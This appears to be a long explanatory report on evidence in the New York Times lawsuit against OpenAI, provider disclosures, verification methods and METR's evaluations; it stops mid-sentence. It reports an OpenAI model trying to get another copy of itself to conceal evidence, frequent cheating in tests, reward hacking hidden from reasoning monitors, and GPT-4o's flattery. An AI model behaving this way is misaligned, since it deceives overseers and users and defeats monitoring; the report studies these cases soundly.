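Exhibit J of the Times's complaint is a set of ChatGPT outputs that copied the newspaper's articles. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force the model to copy. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts used to produce the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

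The prompts would show whether ChatGPT produced the passages from memory or only repeated text that the Times had supplied.

They would also show how many attempts the Times made, which matters for estimating how often ChatGPT copies articles. An exhibit of 100 copied articles would look the same whether the tester sent 200 prompts or 20 million, but the model would have copied in half of the attempts in the first case and in one of every 200,000 in the second.

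OpenAI may once have had the prompts in its records. According to a July 2026 motion by the news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI searched its API logs for the exhibit's examples soon after the Times sued. The result is redacted in the public version. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all of its API logs.

### Searching the training data

Exhibit J could show that a model had memorised particular articles, but the plaintiffs needed the training data to find out how many articles OpenAI had copied. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court ordered OpenAI to set up a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops.

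The news plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the Times had requested a change to the machine, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only had to run its searches again.

The searches identified far more works than the outputs could. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the plaintiffs list more than 10.8 million works. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' own experts place 6.3 million of these in the training data, and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

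The copy of an article in a training file may differ slightly from the original, so the experts need a rule for what counts as a match. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles for which at least 80 per cent of the three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share 16 consecutive words. A 600-word article contains 598 three-word sequences. Changing one word alters at most three of them, so a copy with 39 scattered changes would still meet the 80 per cent threshold. The 16-word requirement makes an accidental match much less likely.

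The plaintiffs' experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models that were not public. According to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the experts obtained some text from less than 2.6 per cent of the works. That is at most about 281,000 of the 10.8 million works, whereas the experts place 6.3 million in the training data. On these figures, a search of the outputs alone would have missed more than 95 per cent of the copied articles. This fits the earlier finding that OLMo could continue fewer than one in 100 passages from its own training data.

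### Twenty million conversations

Training data can show what OpenAI copied, but not what ChatGPT gave its users. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and accepted 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, as a first step. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

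OpenAI argued that at least 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant. Wang answered that conversations without copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence, according to Press Gazette. Calculating how often copying occurred also requires counting those conversations.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in about 20 million conversations, or one in about 830,000. Allowing for chance, this count is compatible with a true average of about 15 to 36 copies per 20 million conversations. At the rate the expert measured, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 copies. The plaintiffs' experts reported lower rates in their own analyses, some slightly lower and some much lower. The longest passages identified were 29 and 43 words.

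OpenAI also describes three tests that used prompts written for the purpose. Each test answers a different question:

| Evidence | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million user conversations | 24 verbatim copies | How often did ordinary use produce a copy? |
| Prompts about 710 random works, with over 68,000 outputs | No copies | How often do questions about a work produce a copy? |
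| OpenAI's expert: over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | 2.3% of the text on average | How much can a determined user extract? |
| Plaintiffs' experts: over 250 million prompts | Some text from under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each of those | How much can experts extract with special access? |

The conversation logs can also help separate memorised text from text that ChatGPT had just found on the web, if they record the search and the pages it returned. OpenAI says that in more than 96 per cent of the instances where the plaintiffs accuse its browsing feature of copying a work, it had received only a short extract in Bing's search results.

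### Logs from before the filter

OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, so later conversations may show no copying even if the model has memorised the articles. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

PPC Land reports that the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets of logs combined. That is about one in 1.6 million, lower than the rate in the 20 million alone. The lower rate is only weak evidence that the filter was not hiding a great deal of copying. If it had been, the earlier logs should have raised the rate, but the experts may have searched the two sets in different ways, and the earlier logs contain no conversations in which ChatGPT used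 web pages.

### Conversations missing from the sample

The 20 million conversations leave out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had objected that users ask for deletion and that many privacy laws provide for it, according to the order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

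The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order. They also say it replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, because it had deleted some and failed to process others.

A tenth of the sample is 2 million conversations. If copying was ten times as common in the missing conversations as in the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 copies instead of 24. Copying would have to be about 90 times as common in the missing conversations for the original sample to have contained 240 copies. The replacements alone are therefore unlikely to have hidden widespread verbatim copying.

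The temporary and deleted chats are a more serious gap, because nobody can now check how people used most of them. Someone who wanted to read an article without paying might well have chosen a temporary chat.

Redactions could also have hidden copies. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, but the plaintiffs say it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made searching harder.

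### The dispute over OpenAI's search tools

Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements about the company's logs, testified on its behalf in January 2026. Wang found that he was poorly prepared and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered him to testify again in April.

On 9 July the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI, largely on the basis of that second testimony. They allege that when they sued, OpenAI already had tools to search its training data and logs, and had used those tools to look for the plaintiffs' articles. According to the motion, OpenAI developed the tools in Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block copied output. By June 2023 the project had collected 78 million conversations and removed personal details from them. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI concealed this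 for two years while telling the court that such searches would require a new system.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In August, OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

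The meaning of "search" in each statement to the court matters a great deal. A tool that can search 78 million prepared conversations may not work on billions of compressed ones, so OpenAI may have been able to search the smaller collection but not the larger one. The plaintiffs call this kind of distinction "semantic gamesmanship", because OpenAI never mentioned the smaller collection when they asked what it could search.

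A technical expert with dated code and records of past searches could establish which tools existed, when they existed, and what they could search. A judge would have to decide from testimony and correspondence whether anyone meant to mislead the court, because the expert could not tell that from the code.

### The motions for judgment without a trial

On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the plaintiffs each asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. OpenAI argues that its training was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The plaintiffs dispute this and ask Stein to find that copying took place at several stages, including when OpenAI acquired the articles and when it trained on them. For now, they seek judgment on ChatGPT's outputs against Microsoft only, saying the same claim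 against OpenAI must wait for a ruling on the sanctions motion.

One part of the fair use test is whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI's economist compared individual users' visits to news sites and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on those visits. OpenAI says the plaintiffs criticised this analysis but did not offer one of their own. Neither the weights nor the training data could settle this dispute, because it concerns what readers did.

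Stein was expected to decide in the following months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The evidence and the rulings up to November 2026 left the main questions in this position:

| Question | Court's findings | The parties' positions | What a technical expert could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
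| Which articles did OpenAI train on? | None yet | Plaintiffs' experts say 6.3 million; OpenAI says there is no evidence for the rest | Which articles match the training files under a stated rule |
| How often did ChatGPT copy articles for users? | None yet | OpenAI says almost never; plaintiffs say the sample is distorted | The rate in the surviving logs |
| Did OpenAI hide its search tools? | Its witness was poorly prepared and the questioning was obstructed | Plaintiffs say yes; OpenAI denies it | Which tools existed on which dates |
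| Was the training fair use? | None yet | OpenAI says yes; plaintiffs say no | Facts relevant to the decision, but not the legal answer |

### How a company obtained its copies

A model that learned from a stolen book can have the same weights as one that learned from a purchased copy. Evidence about how a company acquired its data therefore has to come from download records, contracts, messages and testimony.

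This evidence was important in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors. In June 2025 a federal court in California held that training on books was fair use, but that September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies. The settlement shows how costly the source of the data can be even when a court accepts the training, though it is not a court finding.

Authors suing OpenAI alongside the news organisations also accuse it of pirating their books, according to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to disclose their internal messages about training datasets that the company had deleted (Law360, 2025). The messages could show why OpenAI deleted the datasets, which prompting its models could not reveal.

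The news organisations also say that OpenAI obtained more than 1.8 million Times articles from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes text for language research, under a licence limited to non-commercial use. Outputs might suggest that a model was trained on these articles, but only the acquisition records and the licence can show where OpenAI got them and on what terms.

### Proof in court and in science

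In an American civil case, a party usually has to prove that its claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A probability of 60 per cent is enough, though few scientists would accept a finding on that basis.

A result that passes a scientific test can also fall short of the legal standard. In the earlier example of membership inference, the test had a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but only about 4 per cent of the texts it flagged were in the training data. A lawyer would badly mislead the court by saying that a flagged text had a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake, when the chance was about 96 per cent.

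A court must also reach a decision when the evidence is evenly balanced, whereas a scientist could report that it was inconclusive. The court then rules against the party with the burden of proof. The news organisations argue that OpenAI has this burden on fair use and so must prove that it did not harm their market.

In June 2025, Meta won a fair use ruling against authors in *Kadrey v. Meta* on evidence that the judge described as thin, according to PPC Land. The Times argues that the ruling should not apply to its case, because those authors did not show that the model's outputs competed with their books.

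A court may also punish a party by treating a fact as established. If a company deliberately destroys evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. The news organisations want Stein to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. If he agreed, the finding would count as a fact in the lawsuit, but it would not measure how often ChatGPT copied articles.

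## Provider documents and ways to verify them

A company that lies about its records in court risks punishment, but outside court, most people depend on what a provider chooses to publish. The main document is the system card, a report that a developer releases with a new model to describe the model's training, safety tests and known faults. Some developers also publish summaries of their training data or give written assurances to outside evaluators.

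All of these are statements by an interested party. How much weight they deserve depends on whether anyone else could expose a false statement and whether the statement helps or harms the provider.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 contains one claim that outsiders can check and another that they cannot. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the passage on training data, in which Anthropic wrote that it used public web pages, data from other companies and contractors, data it generated itself, and data from users who had opted in. Anthropic also wrote that its web crawler follows standard practice on robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit.

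Website owners can check the claim about the crawler, because their servers log every request. If a log showed that Anthropic's crawler had fetched a forbidden page, the claim would be false. If logs from thousands of sites showed no such fetches, that would support the claim, although the logs would not reveal a crawler that hid its identity.

Users cannot check Anthropic's claim that it trained only on conversations from people who had opted in. Someone who had refused might find the model repeating one of their private messages, but models rarely repeat training text word for word, so not finding one is weak evidence that the claim is true. Verifying the claim would require comparing the conversations in the training data with each user's setting, and Anthropic holds both records.

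A provider's admission that its model misbehaved is usually better evidence than a reassurance that it didn't, because a company has little reason to invent such incidents. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A report of no incidents would be weaker evidence, because a company that had not looked for any could truthfully write the same report.

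### How much developers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 indicators, each a type of information that a company could publish. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The models assessed included Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores may not describe current practice.

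*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so the lower average does not prove that companies had become more secretive.

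The index measures disclosure, not accuracy. Anthropic received the point for describing how it acquires data largely because of the passage in the Claude 4 system card. That passage does not name the companies that supplied data, and the researchers could not check it against Anthropic's records. A high score therefore means a company has made many statements that others could try to test.

### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

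The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites.

| | EU public summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | The top 10 per cent of scraped domains, by amount of content; fewer for small companies | No list of domains |
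| Datasets | Names of large public datasets; general descriptions of most private ones | Sources or owners of the datasets, in a high-level summary |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Other content | Use of customer data and of AI-generated data | Whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
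| In force | Since August 2025 for new models; from August 2027 for older ones | Since January 2026, for systems released from 2022 onwards |

Neither law requires a list of individual works. One of the EU's ranges for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could report the same range even if one had used thousands of times as much text as the other.

If an EU summary lists a newspaper's domain, the company has clearly admitted scraping the site. If the domain is missing, the company may still have scraped the site but collected too little to put it in the top 10 per cent. The newspaper's articles may also be in the training data through a licensed collection or copies on other sites. The summary is therefore much more useful for confirming that a company used a source than for ruling it out.

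The Commission has been able to enforce the EU requirement since 2 August 2026. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to overturn the law in December 2025, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

### What METR had to take from OpenAI

Even an evaluator that tests a model itself may need the provider's assurances to interpret the results. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Sato, who worked on the evaluation, wrote that METR had redacted details and specific wording of the checklist from the public version, but that no redaction affected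 the conclusions.

METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and this time published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. METR said it had assumed the assurances were true without verifying them. The right-hand column below follows from the role each assurance plays in METR's argument.

| OpenAI's assurance | What would be in doubt if it were false |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Whether the test scores reflected the model's real ability |
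| Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide bad reasoning | METR's search of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Whether OpenAI's own staff could get much more from the model than METR did |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw its security-critical work | The view that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security |
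| Confidential information that OpenAI supplied about METR's forecasting assumptions | The forecast for later models |

METR's main measurement was the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR projected that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered 20 hours too short for the catastrophic risks it was studying.

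If the projection grows in proportion to its starting point, a true time horizon 1.5 times the measured one would have raised the projection above 20 hours. A suppressed ability or an undisclosed technique could plausibly make that much difference. This would have removed much of the support for METR's judgement that the risk was low, but it would not have changed the finding that the model completed particular tasks in METR's tests.

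METR could check for some errors without OpenAI's help. It tried running the model with other software and reviewed failed attempts by hand to find faulty tasks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes but did not change the conclusion. These checks catch ordinary mistakes, but they are less useful against a provider that conceals a relevant fact.

### More access in 2026

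OpenAI gave METR more direct evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, and could read the raw chains of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

The extra access did not produce a clear measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

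OpenAI monitors its models and corrects bad behaviour when it finds it, so later models may behave better or may only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR also said that this kind of evaluation could never establish which has happened, and that finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

Anthropic shared more internal material. It gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for a review that METR (2026) published in March. For a second review, on the risk that AI would automate AI research, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Its argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR (2026) published the second review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to make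 corresponding changes to its public report.

### Why providers withhold information

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Privacy is another reason, because training data and logs can contain users' conversations and other personal information. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

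These reasons are much stronger against publication than against examination by a few people bound to secrecy. They are weaker still when a provider can prove one narrow fact without revealing anything else. Four methods try to do this, and each proves a different claim:

| Method | What a successful check establishes | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | A chip loaded software and weights that match a known fingerprint | The chip's maker, the chip's physical security and the software |
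| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights that match a published commitment produced this reply | The cryptography, the proof software and the description of those weights |
| Rerunning parts of training | The stated data turned one saved version into the next | That the unchecked parts are genuine, and the person who reran the training |
| Supervised access | Named outsiders saw certain material and reached certain conclusions | The outsiders' judgement and the completeness of what they saw |

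### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software and weights load, the processor calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if the software or weights changed. The processor then signs the hash with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The signed hash must also be tied to the customer's encrypted connection, or the provider could show a genuine signed hash from one machine and answer from another.

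The protection causes a fairly small slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second (about 3 per cent), and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by 15 per cent. A commercial provider usually serves many customers at once, so its loss would probably be closer to 3 per cent, although this test used a small model on one chip.

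Anyone can calculate the expected hash for a model with public weights, but customers of a proprietary model need an intermediary to provide it. An auditor could examine the weights in private and publish their hash, and customers could then check that they were getting the audited model. Without the auditor, a matching hash shows only that the model has not changed since the last check.

The software around the model matters as much as the weights. A program could load the advertised model and still send some requests to a cheaper one, so someone has to inspect the code that the hash covers. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source components. They also point out that secure hardware requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and that providers have to agree to use it. Because the provider often has physical control of the machine, the chip must also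 withstand attacks by the provider.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer verify that a reply came from a particular set of weights without having to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it can then supply a proof that the committed weights produced that reply, which the customer can check without learning the weights. If the underlying cryptography is secure, a provider that used other weights could not feasibly produce a valid proof.

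Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system of this kind called FlashProve, which the company released in November. Anthropic suggests FlashProve could expose a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters replies on their way to the user. A valid proof establishes which committed weights produced a particular reply, whereas statistical tests for substitution give only probabilities.

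The drawback is the extra computing that a proof requires. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their weights for each token.) If a reply normally took 10 seconds of computing, the proof would take roughly 12 to 16 minutes on the same equipment.

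A provider could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would raise its computing costs by about 7 to 9.5 per cent. If a dishonest provider used a substitute for 10 per cent of replies, the chance that m randomly chosen replies were all genuine would be 0.9^m. This falls below 5 per cent when m is 29, so customers would need about 29 proofs to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider. Sampling works only if the provider has to commit to its replies before it learns which ones it must prove.

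A proof that a reply came from particular weights does not show that those weights are trustworthy. A provider can commit to a model with a hidden backdoor and then correctly prove that this model wrote every reply. The proof also does not show what data the model was trained on. For these questions, outsiders need an auditor who has examined the committed weights, or a separate proof about training.

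### Proofs of training data

A provider can make its training record checkable by saving the model at regular intervals and publishing a hash of each saved version and of the data used between versions. It publishes the hashes during training so that it cannot change the record afterwards. A verifier later picks some intervals at random, obtains their data and saved versions, and repeats the training to see whether it reproduces the next saved version.

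The computation needed depends on how much training the verifier repeats. Suppose a provider divides training into 1,000 equal intervals and gives false data for 50 of them. If a false interval always fails the check, a verifier who repeats 60 intervals at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false interval, using 6 per cent of the computation of the original training. If only one interval is false, the chance falls to 6 per cent. The method is therefore likely to expose large changes to the reported training history, such as replacing a twentieth of the data, but it can easily miss a small addition. Even a few examples can greatly affect the system if someone has chosen them to plant a particular behaviour.

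The verifier must also check that the first saved version was made of random numbers. Otherwise, it could already contain the effects of data that the provider left out of the record. Differences in rounding between machines leave some room for forged data, although, as described earlier, forging is much harder for large networks than for toy ones.

Whoever repeats the training has to see the data and weights, which again raises concerns about secrecy. A trusted auditor could repeat it on the provider's premises, or secure hardware could run the check and release only the result. Even a complete proof would not show whether the provider had a licence for the data.

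### Supervised access on the provider's premises

The visits to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face were made to investigate a single incident. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that would give METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff members work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

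For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but could not check that evidence against other records.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive internal data to check Anthropic's conclusions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. However, it questioned the company's conclusion about its own early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed.

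Outside readers still saw only part of the evidence for these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

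The provider's control over publication has varied as much as the access:

| METR's work | Evidence from the provider | Provider's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, its reasoning and unverified assurances | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model, raw reasoning and questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the text |
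| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR said that OpenAI's right of approval did not change the evaluation's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A favourable review is weaker evidence when the provider can veto it, because readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. A right to redact facts weakens the evidence less if the evaluator can still publish its verdict and say what is missing.

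METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. It still depends on companies to invite it, and a company may stop inviting it after a critical report.

### Assurance levels and regulators' powers

Audits with such different access should not all be given equal weight. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to indicate how much an auditor has verified. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced models. At this level, auditors can mainly comment on a particular system.

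At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole more broadly. Brundage and colleagues propose it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's work inside Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 than its 2025 evaluations of OpenAI's models did. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, would let auditors take still less on trust. The methods for proving facts about weights and training could help, but FlashProve is still a prototype, and an auditor would also need to know that the company had not left other models or records out of the audit.

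Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to force companies to answer, which an auditor who works by invitation lacks. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

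For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention weights here, though the phrase seems broad enough to include them. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains, so the public may learn the outcome of an evaluation without seeing the evidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this cannot replace public transparency. A regulator with access to a model can check a provider's claims far better than the public,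 but the public must then rely on the regulator's statement as well as the provider's.

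## Causes found in weights and training records

Even a model's provider may not know why it behaves badly. The provider can search its training data, reward signals and saved versions of the model for a cause, but these records usually show only what came before the behaviour. To confirm a suspected cause, someone has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Flattery after an update to GPT-4o

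On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Users could see the change in tone but could only guess whether it came from new training, a new system prompt or ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

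Late that Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model. A system prompt can suppress a habit that training has put into the weights, so an outsider who saw the replies improve after Sunday's change could not have concluded that the old prompt was the cause.

The restored version gave more balanced replies, which is strong evidence that the update caused the flattery but does not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and reported no experiment that separated them. A full experiment would need eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination of the three changes. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before it combines them, so it may already have had some of these versions,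 but none of its standard tests before release measured flattery.

### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI had better evidence about a stranger habit, its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. Outsiders noticed this, and Wired then reported an instruction in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction showed that OpenAI knew about the habit, but it did not show what caused it.

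OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. Outsiders could have discovered this difference by asking the same questions under each personality.

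Finding the cause in training required OpenAI's records. One reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies to the same tasks without those words. OpenAI also found that, over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

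OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy replies to the others. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged goblins in Nerdy replies. The evidence that it caused them elsewhere is weaker, because the parallel rise could have had another cause, such as a second reward that favoured whimsical metaphors in every reply. OpenAI did not report training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. It later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the next model mentions fewer goblins, it will be hard to say which change was responsible.

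### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a fault in a small training run. A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Outsiders could not have noticed the fault, because the run was not part of any released model.

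Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's choice of words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

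Google also found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer covered the reasoning. This is more direct evidence of a cause than OpenAI gave for the flattery or the goblins, because the suspected cause was present in one run and absent in the other. But there was only one run of each kind, and they may have differed in other ways. The comparison also concerns only what the model wrote about hacking, so it doesn't show whether the penalty caused the increase in hacking itself.

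### Faults in the serving software

Sometimes the cause lies outside the weights and training records. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic directly addressed accusations against it in a status notice. Anthropic later wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blames three faults in the software that runs the models:

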